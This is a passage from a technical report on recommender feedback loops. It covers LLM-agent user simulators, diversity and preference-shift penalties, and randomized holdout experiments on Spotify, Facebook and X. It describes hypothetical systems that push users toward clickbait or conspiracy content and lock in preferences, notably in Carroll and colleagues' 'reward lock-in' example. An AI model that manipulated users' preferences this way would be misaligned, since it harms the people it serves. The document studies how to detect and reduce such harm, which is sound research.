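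*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard model of how groups form opinions, to discussions between language models. In simplified form:

next opinion = a × average opinion of the others + (1 − a) × own initial opinion

The susceptibility, a, averaged over 80% for every kind of model tested. With a = 0.8, an agent whose opinion starts at 0.8 in a group that averages 0.3 would move to 0.4 in one step. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025), the agents' opinions shifted more abruptly than the Friedkin–Johnsen model predicted, though the results for whole groups were often similar. Both studies compared agents with a mathematical model, so they don't establish how far people would have moved in the same discussions.

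If agents are too easily influenced, they could cause two opposite errors in a test for entrenchment. Their preferences would follow a narrowing feed too closely, which would make the feed look more harmful than it is. But they would also give up an opinion too easily when the feed changed or they saw counter-evidence, which would make entrenchment look less serious than it is. A developer can't assume that these errors cancel out.

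These studies are about opinions rather than tastes in toys or films, and newer models may do better. But a developer who uses language models as simulated users should have to show that the models change the way people do.

### Checking a simulator

The usual check is to hold back some of each real user's choices and see how well the simulator predicts them. The developer should compare the simulator's accuracy with that of a simple rule, such as always picking the most popular item. If the simulator isn't more accurate than the rule, it isn't ready for more demanding uses.

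Passing this check is weak evidence that the simulator gets long-term change right. In the news app example, the three rules for preferences predict that immigration will get 60.1%, 59.9% and 59.6% of the clicks in the second round. A developer would need tens of thousands of clicks to distinguish the highest from the lowest. Yet by the tenth round, immigration's share of the feed is 98%, 88% or 68%, depending on the rule. In Feng and colleagues' results, simulated exploring and passive users behaved in opposite ways, but both agreed with real choices 68% of the time, so the test couldn't show which were more realistic.

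To check whether the simulator reproduces change over time, the developer can give it a user's history up to June, then show it the lists the user actually saw from July to December. The simulated choices should drift in the same direction and at the same speed as the real ones. The developer should compare how the drift varies across users as well as its average, since a simulator could get the average right while missing a small group whose choices narrowed sharply.

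An even better check uses an experiment the company has already run. If the company randomly assigned users to two old policies and one made their clicks more varied, the simulator should reproduce that difference without being fitted to the results. This tests whether it can predict the effect of changing the policy, which is the main thing the developer wants from it. Its predictions will still be less certain for a policy unlike any the company has tried.

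The developer should also run the test with several simulators that make different assumptions, such as one in which reading builds interest and another in which it causes boredom. Each simulator needs repeated runs with different random numbers. *T-RECS* reports large differences between runs of its simulation with adaptive creators and averages the results of hundreds of runs.

Different simulators can share a mistake. In both RecLoop and the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, every user has to pick exactly one item per round. A user who dislikes all five toys on offer must still pick one, and the recommender then trains on that choice as if it showed interest. Letting users choose nothing would be a simple improvement.

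Finally, a run with frozen preferences shows how much narrowing the loop produces by itself. To freeze a language-model agent's preferences, the developer would stop updating its profile and leave recent choices out of its memory. In the news app example, immigration's share of the feed rises by 38 percentage points with frozen preferences and by 48 when reading builds interest. Most of the narrowing therefore doesn't depend on the reader changing. When reading causes boredom, the share rises by only 18 points, so the change in preferences partly counteracts the loop.

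### Conclusions that survive a wrong simulator

The size of an effect is the least reliable result. RecLoop does not show that a real shop's recommendations would narrow by a certain percentage after 15 retrainings, and its researchers warn against reading it that way.

Claims about what can happen are much safer. Chaney and colleagues showed that retraining can make people's behavior more alike even if their preferences stay the same. Real people's preferences do change, but that doesn't affect the claim, which is only that people can come to behave more alike without their preferences converging.

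Rankings of policies are somewhere in between. If one policy narrows feeds more than another regardless of whether reading builds interest, causes boredom or does neither, the ranking doesn't depend on which is true. A ranking from one simulator is weaker evidence, especially if the simulator might favor one of the policies. For example, RecLoop's agents chose products by reading their descriptions, and TIGER's codes also came from product text. This may have helped TIGER find varied products that the agents would pick. TIGER might not do as well with shoppers who care about things the text leaves out.

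A simulation is therefore better for finding problems than for ruling them out. If a policy narrows feeds under every plausible assumption, the developer has a good reason to change it before anyone uses it. A result that shows no narrowing is weaker evidence, because the simulated users may lack what makes real people vulnerable. None of the simulations described here gave users evidence about a factual claim and checked whether they responded as they should. Such a test could also mislead. A simulated rail sceptic might read a year of one-sided stories and then accept the auditor's prediction immediately, because the language model simulating the sceptic accepts most of the text it is given.

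## Using an indicator as a training penalty

If a simulation shows that a policy will narrow people's feeds, the developer can retrain the policy to avoid this. The usual way is to subtract an indicator from the engagement that training would otherwise maximize:

reward = engagement − β × indicator

As in the side-effect penalty, β sets how much extra engagement is needed to offset each unit of the indicator. Suppose the news app measures engagement in clicks per visit, and the indicator is the fall in a reader's effective number of topics since January. A feed that has gone from 4 topics to 2.56 gets a penalty of 1.44β. If β is 0.5, the penalty is 0.72 clicks, so training will favor the narrower feed only if it brings in more than 0.72 extra clicks per visit. Someone has to choose β by deciding how many clicks per visit a topic is worth, because the right value can't be derived mathematically.

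### Indicators that work during training

Training adjusts a system in many small steps, and each step needs a reward. A penalty therefore has to be available quickly and depend on what the system did. List diversity meets both conditions, because software can calculate it before anyone sees the list, and the system chose every item. Comparing the list with January's feed also requires the reader's exposure log, which most platforms can store.

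Responsiveness to evidence is much harder to use. Researchers have to test real people, ideally after they have used the assistant for weeks. By then, it may have given each person hundreds of answers. A randomized experiment can show that the assistant made people less responsive, but not which answers caused this, so the developer doesn't know which ones to penalize.

One solution is to use simulated users. After each conversation, the training program could show the simulated user the auditor's prediction about the rail line and penalize the assistant if the user's belief moved too little or too much. This takes seconds, but language models playing people tend to change their opinions too easily, so the assistant might get almost no penalty for conversations that would make real people stubborn.

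The other solution is to run slow experiments with real people and use the results to adjust a penalty that is faster to compute. For example, if a month-long experiment found that one-sided answers made people less responsive to evidence, the developer could increase the penalty for one-sidedness in the next training run. Experiments of that length would allow only about a dozen adjustments a year.

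### Choosing items that differ from one another

Many platforms add variety by re-ranking, which means reordering or replacing items after the main model has scored them. A common method is maximal marginal relevance, which *QD-Rec* (2026) credits to a 1998 paper by Carbonell and Goldstein. It builds a list one item at a time, always adding the item with the highest score:

score = λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity

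Relevance is how well the item matches the user's interests, and similarity is how closely it resembles the most similar item already on the list.

Suppose the news app has already picked a story about new visa rules, which has a relevance of 0.9, and needs a second story. The last three columns show each candidate's score for different values of λ.

| Candidate | Relevance | Similarity to the visa story | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.5 |
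|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum ruling | 0.85 | 0.80 | **0.52** | 0.355 | 0.025 |
| Hospital waiting times | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.46 | **0.39** | **0.25** |
| Chess tournament | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.125 | 0.075 |

With λ = 0.7, the asylum story scores 0.7 × 0.85 − 0.3 × 0.80, or 0.355, and the hospital story scores 0.7 × 0.60 − 0.3 × 0.10, or 0.39. The app therefore picks the hospital story, although the reader is less likely to want it. With λ = 0.8, it picks the asylum story. Each unit of similarity cancels out (1 − λ)/λ units of relevance, which is 0.25 when λ is 0.8 and 1 when λ is 0.5. *Paper Circle* (2026), a tool for finding research papers, sets λ to 0.8 in its ordinary mode and 0.5 in its "discovery" mode.

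Re-ranking leaves the model unchanged, so it isn't strictly a training penalty. It still affects later training on clicks, because people can only click on what the re-ranked list contains. A developer can also put the diversity term into training, which removes the need for a separate re-ranking step. *Inducing Diversity in Differentiable Search Indexing* (2025) does this for a search system.

Maximal marginal relevance compares items only within a single list. An app that showed the same visa, hospital and chess coverage every day would get good scores while the reader's range shrank over the year. The method also doesn't guarantee that a platform will recommend more of its catalog. *FedFlex* (2025) tested it in a small user study of Netflix series. Re-ranking raised the number of different series recommended from 35 to 43 with one algorithm, but reduced catalog coverage with another.

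A determinantal point process, or DPP, scores a whole set of items together. For two items with relevance q₁ and q₂ and similarity s, the score is the determinant of a 2×2 matrix:

score = q₁²q₂² − (q₁q₂s)² = q₁²q₂²(1 − s²)

*Result Diversification in Search and Recommendation* (2022) explains the two-item case as relevance minus similarity. The visa and asylum stories score 0.21 together, and the visa and hospital stories 0.29. A DPP draws sets at random in proportion to their scores, so it would choose the second pair about 1.4 times as often as the first. For larger sets, the determinant measures the squared volume that the items' vectors span. The vectors of similar items point in nearly the same direction, so they add little volume.

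### Setting a target or a limit

Calibration can also serve as a penalty. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, reviewed 53 papers on the method and found that most use a version of this formula:

score of a list = (1 − λ) × total relevance − λ × distance from the target mix

Here a higher λ means more weight on calibration, the reverse of its role in maximal marginal relevance. Finding the best list would take too long, so developers usually build the list one item at a time from about 100 of the most relevant items. To keep the Kullback–Leibler divergence from becoming infinite when a topic is missing from the list, they commonly mix about 1% of the target distribution into the list's distribution first.

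Corrêa da Silva and Jannach warn that calibration can reduce diversity for someone whose history contains only one interest. This is a serious problem for a penalty meant to prevent narrowing, since the people with the narrowest histories would get the narrowest feeds. One approach in their review combines the user's history with a system-wide target chosen by experts. That would give these users some variety, and the feed couldn't gradually change the experts' target.

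Instead of using a weighted penalty, a developer can set a limit, for example by maximizing relevance while allowing no more than half the list to cover one topic. The limit holds however much relevance is lost, whereas a weighted penalty allows less variety when the gain in relevance is large enough. Suppose the asylum ruling becomes major news and its relevance rises from 0.85 to 0.95. Under the weighted penalty with λ = 0.7, its score rises to 0.425 and it displaces the hospital story. Under the limit, a list of two stories would still include the hospital story. But if the chess story were the only alternative, the app would have to show it, despite its relevance of 0.20.

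During training, software can enforce a limit on the indicator by raising the indicator's weight while the system breaks the limit and lowering it once the system complies. The developer should record that weight, because it shows how much the limit reduces engagement.

None of these methods balances viewpoints unless the developer builds that in. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026), which is about AI systems that retrieve documents before answering, points out that documents on the same side can use different arguments and wording, so balance requires an explicit limit on how many documents support each side.

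### Results on real platforms

Making recommendations more varied can make them much worse in other ways. In *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes*, Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues (2025) tested DPPs on pass Culture, a French government app that gives young people credit to spend on culture such as books, films and concerts. For ten days, about 400,000 users each got one of three versions. The ordinary version had no DPP. The other two used a DPP to pick 60 varied items from the 1,000 that best matched the user. One of these gave more weight to items the user was likely to want, and the other considered only how different the items were.

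The researchers gave each recommendation up to 6.5 points for novelty, including 2.5 if its category was new to the user and 2 if the type of venue was new.

| Version | Click rate | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|
| No DPP | 0.54% | 3.13 |
| DPP, weighted by the user's interests | 0.34% | 3.51 |
| DPP, variety only | 0.29% | 3.59 |

The weighted DPP raised novelty by 12% and reduced the click rate by 37%. Ignoring the user's interests raised novelty by only another 2% and reduced clicks by a further 14%, so the extra novelty wasn't worth the lost clicks. Before the live test, the researchers had estimated that the weighted version would reduce relevance by 24%. That estimate used a different measure and mostly active users, but a developer who relied on it to set the weight would probably have underestimated the loss of clicks.

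The novelty score measures exposure, so it doesn't show whether people tried more new things. If people were equally likely to click on familiar and unfamiliar items, multiplying the click rate by the novelty score gives a rough measure of how much novelty they clicked on. That measure falls from 1.69 to 1.19, or 29%. The app may have offered young people a wider range of culture while leading them to explore less of it. Ten days is also too short to tell whether an unfamiliar recommendation leads someone to a theater months later.

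Variety doesn't always reduce engagement. *DEGR* (2026) reports a seven-day test of a re-ranking system on the homepage of the Chinese shopping site JD. The click rate rose by 1.22% with an "exploration diversity constraint" and by 0.72% without it. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) describes an earlier one-month test of a news recommender that used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards over time. The recommender raised both the click rate and the diversity of the articles people read, but some of its features, including extra exploration, didn't always have the expected effect.

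A developer can also reduce narrowing without a diversity penalty by adding training data about interests that the system would never test on its own. *ConAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this method at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. Each time the platform produces a feed, it has a small chance of inserting a randomly chosen video at a random position. The platform trains a second model on people's reactions to these videos and uses that model's scores for the final ranking. The second model also learns from the main model, but only on examples where the main model predicts better.

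In a live test on 10% of traffic, the number of categories in which users showed a clear interest over a week rose by 0.097%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.01% to 0.18%. The concentration of categories within a session fell by 0.083%. Slightly more people used the app each day, and watch time didn't change measurably. These effects are very small. If the average user had ten interests, a 0.097% rise would add about one interest for every hundred users. Feeds could still be narrowing under both the old ranking and the new one.

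The feedback loop between recommendations and clicks can narrow a feed, but it can also help widen one if people are first shown unfamiliar items. *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (2025) describes a test on 10% of users of the Chinese shopping app Dewu. The developers added a source of recommendations based on interests that users might have but hadn't yet shown. Novelty rose by nearly 5%, though diversity rose by only about 0.2%. When people clicked on the new items, the app's other models quickly learned from those clicks.

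### Penalizing changes in preferences

A varied feed can still push people's tastes in a particular direction. In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues therefore penalize changes in preferences directly. They value the user's choices under different preferences, as in the comparison described earlier, and penalize the gap between current and "safe" preferences:

distance = E_now − E_safe

E stands for engagement, valued under a given set of preferences. The distance is large when a user enjoys something now that they would have disliked under the safe preferences. The researchers use two kinds of safe preferences: the user's initial ones, and those the user would have developed with a random feed. Subtracting both distances gives:

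reward = E_now − ν₁(E_now − E_initial) − ν₂(E_now − E_random)

This can be rearranged as:

reward = (1 − ν₁ − ν₂)E_now + ν₁E_initial + ν₂E_random

Adding the penalties is therefore equivalent to valuing each choice in three ways and taking a weighted average. Carroll and colleagues give all three equal weight, so ν₁ = ν₂ = 1/3. The penalties are too strong if ν₁ and ν₂ add up to more than 1, because the weight on E_now in the rearranged formula becomes negative and the system scores higher by showing people things they currently dislike.

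At each step, the training program calculates the reward using the preference model learned from past logs. It estimates the user's initial preferences from their history, predicts how a random feed would have changed them, and calculates the chosen item's value under each set of preferences. The table adds two penalized policies to the two compared earlier. All four were trained and scored using the simulation's true rules. The combined score is the sum of the three values, apart from rounding.

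| Policy trained for | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Immediate engagement, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term engagement, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

With long-term training, the penalty reduced engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, and raised the combined score from 6.33 to 16.05. The penalized policy was trained to maximize the combined score, so the large increase shows that the training worked, not that users were better off. The researchers' plots give better evidence, showing that users' preferences stayed closer to their initial preferences and to those they would have developed with a random feed. This is an improvement only if those preferences are good ones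 to have.

The penalized long-term policy also served users' old tastes better than their current ones. Its items were worth 6.21 under users' initial preferences and 5.28 under their current ones, so the "distance" was −0.93. A true distance can't be negative, and a negative value here adds to the reward, which encourages the system to keep serving tastes users no longer have.

A real developer would have only the learned model, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the long-term training using that model in place of users. They then scored the resulting policies in two ways.

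| Policy trained on the learned model | Combined score, true rules | Combined score, learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Without penalty | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| With penalty | 15.52 | 15.15 |

Training on the learned model worked almost as well as training on the true users, with a penalized score of 15.52 compared with 16.05. The learned model gave the unpenalized policy more than twice its true score, perhaps because that policy pushed users toward preferences that were rare in the logs. But the model still scored the penalized policy much higher, so a developer using its scores would have correctly chosen that policy while underestimating the benefit by about a third.

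This is encouraging, but the test was small. The recommender could choose from only six kinds of list, and all the users started with similar preferences.

A simpler proposal is to train for immediate engagement only, so that the system gains nothing from changing what people will like later. In the first table, this policy did less harm than the unpenalized long-term policy, but it still moved people's preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that a short horizon can even make some kinds of influence worse. A system trained only for the next click may choose clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later. They note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A longer horizon can also improve the results of training with a penalty. In the first table, the penalized policy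 had a combined score of 16.05 with long-term training and 12.90 without it.

### Problems with the baselines

As mentioned earlier, using people's initial preferences as a baseline rewards a system for keeping them as they are. Suppose a reader has spent a year reading almost nothing but immigration news and has just become curious about science. The app can show one of two stories:

| Preferences used to value the story | Science story | Immigration story |
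|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Initial | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Random feed | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 1.4 | 1.6 |

With equal weights, the app shows the immigration story, although the reader would now much rather read about science. Without the initial preferences, the science story would score higher, at 1.2 to 0.7. The penalty has caused entrenchment, because an old preference keeps shaping the feed after the reader has started to move on. The "initial" preferences are also only the ones the reader had when the developer started measuring, and an earlier version of the app may have helped create them.

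Carroll, Foote and colleagues call the extreme version of this problem "reward lock-in". In one of their examples, an AI system can turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the developer records his preferences, the best policy under those preferences is to keep showing him such content and to draw him back in if he loses interest. Recording his preferences again may not help, because by then he may ask for more of the same.

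The random-feed baseline allows people's preferences to change. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare a user with someone who could see all the available content and fully control how their own preferences developed. Data on such a person is impossible to collect, so they use a random feed, which at least doesn't deliberately favor any user or topic.

A random feed isn't a neutral baseline, because it has the same mix as the catalog. If 60% of an app's stories are about celebrities, about 60% of its random feed will be too, and the publisher could change what counts as a "natural" preference by buying more celebrity news. People without a recommender find stories by searching, following friends' suggestions and reading what editors put on the front page, rather than at random. A group of users without the recommender would be a more realistic baseline, though slower and more expensive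 to study.

Even a perfect estimate of how someone would have changed without the system has a drawback as a baseline, because a tutor or a therapy chatbot is useful partly for causing changes that wouldn't have happened otherwise. If the baseline is someone who never learned statistics, a tutor gets little credit for teaching them to enjoy the subject. Carroll, Foote and colleagues also consider a strict constraint that requires people's preferences to develop exactly as they would have without the system. In most of their examples, the only policy that satisfies this constraint is to do nothing.

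Another proposed constraint allows some influence. It accepts a policy only if the policy is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. This would allow a tutor whose help a student would value both before and after learning the subject. But it lets every possible future self rule out a policy, including selves that only a bad system would produce. Bob would now object to a system that showed him conspiracy content, while the conspiracy theorist he could become would object to one that hid it, so doing nothing is again the only acceptable policy.

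## Comparing users with a randomized holdout group

After releasing a system, a developer can find out how people would have changed without it by keeping a randomly chosen group, the holdout, off the system. Because the choice is random, the holdout and the other users should be alike on average at the start, even in ways nobody has measured. Events such as elections and school holidays also affect both groups. If one group later sees a narrower range of stories or responds less to evidence, and the difference is too large to be a coincidence, the system probably caused it.

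### Setting up the experiment

To learn what six months of personalized recommendations do to readers, the news app's developer should randomize accounts rather than visits. If the app chose a feed at random on every visit, each reader would get a mixture of both feeds, and any slow change would affect everyone equally.

The developer then has to decide what the holdout gets instead, because this is the baseline for every result.

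| What the holdout gets | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| Random stories | The effect of selecting stories at all |
| The most popular stories | The effect of personalization |
| The newest stories first | The effect of ranking |
| An older version of the recommender | The effect of the latest changes |
| No app | The effect of the whole app |

An older version is often the easiest to arrange, but it can hide narrowing that both versions cause.

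Before the experiment starts, the developer should register its length, its outcomes and the formula for each outcome. Someone who tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5% level has a 64% chance of getting at least one statistically significant result even if there are no effects. The formulas matter because a single index can combine what people saw with what they believe. Cunningham (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers paid people to stay off Facebook for a month and reported that political polarization fell by 0.16 standard deviations. Their index included a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view, which leaving Facebook would obviously affect. Without that question, the effect was half as large and no longer statistically significant.

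Some people will switch feeds or ignore their instructions, but the analyst should still count them in the group they were assigned to. If a fifth of the holdout returns to the personalized feed and the feed's true effect is 0.10 standard deviations, the assigned groups will differ by about 0.08. Dividing that difference by 0.8 gives the effect on people who kept to their assigned feed. Removing the people who switched would be worse, because readers who stay on a dull feed for six months may be unusual.

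### Adding a test of responsiveness

In the last weeks of the experiment, while both groups still have their assigned feeds, researchers can give everyone the evidence test described earlier. The outcome is the difference between the groups in c₂, the log-odds regression's measure of how much people respond to unwelcome evidence.

The app's logs record what the same people saw, so one experiment can measure both narrowing and responsiveness. It can't show that the narrowing caused the loss of responsiveness, since the feed might have caused each separately. To test that, the developer would need to give a third group a personalized feed that is deliberately kept varied.

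### How many people it takes

For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 comes from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With d = 0.05, n is about 6,300. Halving d to 0.025 would quadruple n to about 25,000.

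If one group is very large, the other needs only about 3,100 people, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. This helps more with measuring exposure, which the app can easily log for millions of users, than with measuring beliefs, which requires researchers to survey people in both groups.

Measuring a difference in responsiveness usually takes more people than comparing two averages. Suppose half of each group gets unwelcome evidence and the other half gets a placebo. The effect of the evidence in each group is the difference between its two halves, and the system's effect on responsiveness is the difference between those two effects. This estimate combines the errors of four averages instead of two, each from half as many people, so its variance is four times as large. Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations therefore takes about 25,000 people per group.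 If the evidence moves the holdout by half a standard deviation, a difference of that size means the system has removed a tenth of people's response.

Asking each person about several claims reduces the number of people needed. But if people who are stubborn about one claim tend to be stubborn about the others, asking one person about five claims provides less information than asking five people about one claim each.

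### Personalized podcasts at Spotify

The Spotify figures mentioned earlier come from a randomized experiment. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) studied 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never streamed or followed a podcast on the app. For two weeks in 2019, everyone had a shelf of ten suggested podcasts near the top of the home screen. For one group, a neural network picked the podcasts using each user's music listening and demographic information. The other group got the most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country.

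Spotify had sorted its users into 10,000 "buckets" and assigned whole buckets at random, 86 to one group and 94 to the other. People in the same bucket had been through the same earlier experiments, which might have affected them in similar ways. Treating all 852,937 people as independent could therefore have made the results look more certain than they were, so Holtz and colleagues allowed for similarities within buckets when they calculated their margins of error.

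Personalization raised the number of podcasts streamed by 29%. Its effect on diversity depends on which users the analyst includes. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, the entropy of the categories they streamed was 11.5% lower with personalization, but among everyone in the experiment it was 21% higher. The results differ because someone who streams nothing has an entropy of zero, and personalization got 36% more people to stream something.

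Neither figure is a good measure of narrowing. The 21% mostly reflects new listeners, while the 11.5% compares two sets of listeners who may differ, since some people in the personalized group would have streamed nothing without personalization. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have streamed a podcast in either group, and found a similar fall. But they had to assume that age, gender and account age explained the relevant differences between these people and those who streamed only because of personalization. Measuring the diversity of the shelf would have avoided this problem, because everyone was given one whether or not they listened.

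The experiment measured consumption, not attitudes or responsiveness to evidence. Spotify calculated both sets of suggestions from earlier data and never updated them, so the experiment left out the closed loop, and the fall in diversity came from a single fixed list. The difference between the groups shrank quickly after the two weeks and in some cases disappeared. In late May, Spotify gave the personalized shelf to everyone, so researchers could no longer use these groups to measure the effects of months of personalization.

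### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

Researchers working with Meta ran larger tests of political effects from late September to late December 2020. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithms to feeds that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political knowledge and polarization didn't change significantly.

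On Facebook, the chronological feed contained more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences than the algorithmic feed did. But according to *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, a post by solomonmg, the study's supplement shows that the chronological feed also contained more political content from like-minded sources. Whether the algorithm narrowed people's feeds therefore depends on which of these measures the analyst chooses.

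Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, changed exposure more directly by moving posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups down the feed for half of 23,377 Facebook users. Like-minded posts made up 36% of what the treated users saw, compared with 54% in the control group. Posts from the other side rose only from 21% to 28%, and posts from sources on neither side rose from 26% to 36%. Treated users were also more likely to react to a like-minded post when they saw one.

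None of the eight main measures of attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each. For affective polarization, which compares people's feelings about their own party with their feelings about the other, they could have detected an effect as small as 0.019 standard deviations in their sample. The formula above gives 0.037 for groups of that size. The extra precision, equivalent to having nearly four times as many participants, probably came from adjusting for people's characteristics and the answers they gave before the experiment.

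Both experiments measured exposure and attitudes, but neither gave people evidence of known strength and measured their response. They are good evidence that a few months with a different feed didn't change political attitudes much, but they don't show whether participants became more or less willing to change their minds.

The main published criticism concerns the control group in the chronological experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election to reduce the spread of misinformation. In a separate dataset, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24%. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological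 one. If the emergency changes reduced the algorithmic feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment and did not affect the chronological feed, the gap without them would have been about 22%.

That calculation is rough because Bagchi and colleagues define untrustworthy sources differently, the changes didn't cover the whole experiment, and election misinformation was probably changing at the same time. They also note that the original paper acknowledged other ranking systems might have given different results. Courthouse News reports that *Science* published a response from the original researchers along with the criticism.

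Random assignment still made the comparison fair for those three months, but the criticism seems right that the results may not hold for Facebook's ordinary algorithm, because one of the two feeds was partly an emergency version. A platform could prevent this problem by keeping the old version running for a third group. At a minimum, it should give researchers a dated list of major changes so they can report results from before and after each one.

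### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues didn't need the platform's cooperation, because users could choose the chronological or algorithmic feed in their settings. The researchers paid people to stay on the feed they were assigned. Of the 4,965 who finished, 1,206 had previously used the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one.

Among the 1,206 people, switching to the algorithmic feed produced the conservative shift described earlier, 0.12 standard deviations on an overall index of political attitudes. Among the 3,759 people, switching the algorithm off changed the index by only 0.02, which was not statistically significant. The first result comes from groups of only about 600 people, for which the formula gives a detectable difference of 0.16. Adjusting for other data made smaller differences detectable, but effects that reach significance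 in small samples tend to be overestimates. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.21, so the true effect could be a third of the reported one.

People who had chosen the chronological feed were also slightly older and more educated. The results held when the researchers weighted the two samples to match, though they acknowledge that the samples may have differed in unmeasured ways, such as how much people like to be in control.

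The researchers measured exposure with a browser extension, used by some participants, that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Posts from news organizations appeared 58% less often in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and conservative posts appeared 20% more often. The researchers also checked what each person's chronological feed would contain after the experiment. It had 60% more posts from conservative accounts for people who had switched to the algorithm than for those who had stayed on the chronological feed, because the two groups had followed different accounts in the meantime.

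The experiment therefore measured exposure and attitudes, but not responsiveness to evidence. The same is true of another study that Gauthier and colleagues cite, which reordered X feeds to show more or less partisan hostility and found an effect on affective polarization.

### When the groups affect each other

Holdout users still share a platform with everyone else. If the news app makes most readers more interested in immigration, they will share more stories about it, and some of those stories will reach the holdout. Writers will also notice what gets read. Munger argues that audience feedback to producers is by far the largest effect of social media, and that experiments on individual users miss it. If the whole newsroom starts writing about immigration, both groups' feeds get narrower and the difference between them stays small.

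To reduce this problem, the developer can randomize whole towns or clusters of friends, so that most of the people a user hears from are in the same group. Effects on writers may require randomizing whole countries or languages. The drawback is that people in the same cluster resemble each other, so each one adds less information. The required sample grows by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of people per cluster and ρ is how strongly their outcomes are correlated. With clusters of 100 and a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is 2.98, so each group needs about 18,700 people instead of 6,300. If the clusters are whole countries, there may be too few of them to learn much.

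The groups can also affect each other through training data. Suppose the holdout gets an older recommender, but the developer retrains it every night on everyone's clicks. It will learn from readers whose feeds have already narrowed, and its lists will start to look like theirs. Conversely, if the holdout gets random stories, its clicks could make the main recommender's lists less narrow than they would otherwise be. The developer can prevent this by training a separate model for each group, using only that group's clicks and the same number of users. Freezing both sets of recommendations, as Spotify did, also keeps the groups separate, but it removes the feedback loop between clicks and recommendations, which the developer may want to study.

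### People who leave and effects that take years

People may leave one group more often than the other. In the X experiment, 22.7% of those who had to change feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9% of those who didn't. Even that small gap would bias the comparison if the people who left would all have had unusually high or low scores.

Gauthier and colleagues dealt with this by calculating Lee bounds, which show the best and worst cases. The group with fewer dropouts has about 2.3% too many people left, so the analyst removes the 2.3% with the highest scores and recalculates the effect, then repeats this from the full group, removing the lowest scores instead. For scores that follow a bell curve, this moves the group's average by about 0.055 standard deviations either way. A two-point difference in dropout could therefore leave a study designed to detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations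 unable to rule out zero effect. Paying people to finish, and following up those who stop using the app, may be a better use of money than recruiting more participants.

Short trials can also miss effects that build up over years, so a small result from one can't rule out a large effect over a decade. Cunningham makes this argument about the 2020 experiments, which surveyed people's attitudes after an average of about six weeks of treatment. The experiments also changed each participant's feed but not those of their friends and family. He guesses that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments would detect. An effect of 0.03 standard deviations would then become 0.3 to 0.6, compared with growth of about 1.1 standard deviations in US affective polarization over 40 years. Cunningham still doubts that social media is the main cause, partly because polarization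 had been growing for 20 years before social media existed.

The obvious remedy is a longer holdout. Spotify kept some groups of users out of home-screen experiments for the long term. A developer could also randomly assign people to one, three or twelve months of the personalized feed and check whether the effect grows. New accounts are especially useful because the X results suggest that existing users may already have gone through the most important change. Nyhan and colleagues likewise recommend longer experiments and experiments on new users.

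### Withholding a feed or imposing one

A holdout can deprive people of something useful or expose them to something harmful. The chronological feeds in 2020 showed people more untrustworthy content during an election. A platform with filters against fraud or dangerous misinformation should probably keep them on for both groups, even though the experiment will then measure only the rest of the system.

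Nyhan and colleagues chose to reduce like-minded content rather than increase it because earlier research had linked such content to polarized attitudes. They also planned to stop the experiment before the election if measures of participants' welfare changed much more than expected, and participants could withdraw while it was running. The researchers acknowledge that testing only a reduction limits their findings, since an increase in like-minded content might polarize people more than a reduction depolarizes them.

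The X experiment moved some people onto an algorithmic feed they hadn't been using. They had agreed to take part and were paid, but the accounts they followed because of the feed could keep influencing them after the study ended. Researchers could give participants a list of the accounts they started following during the experiment and an easy way to unfollow them.

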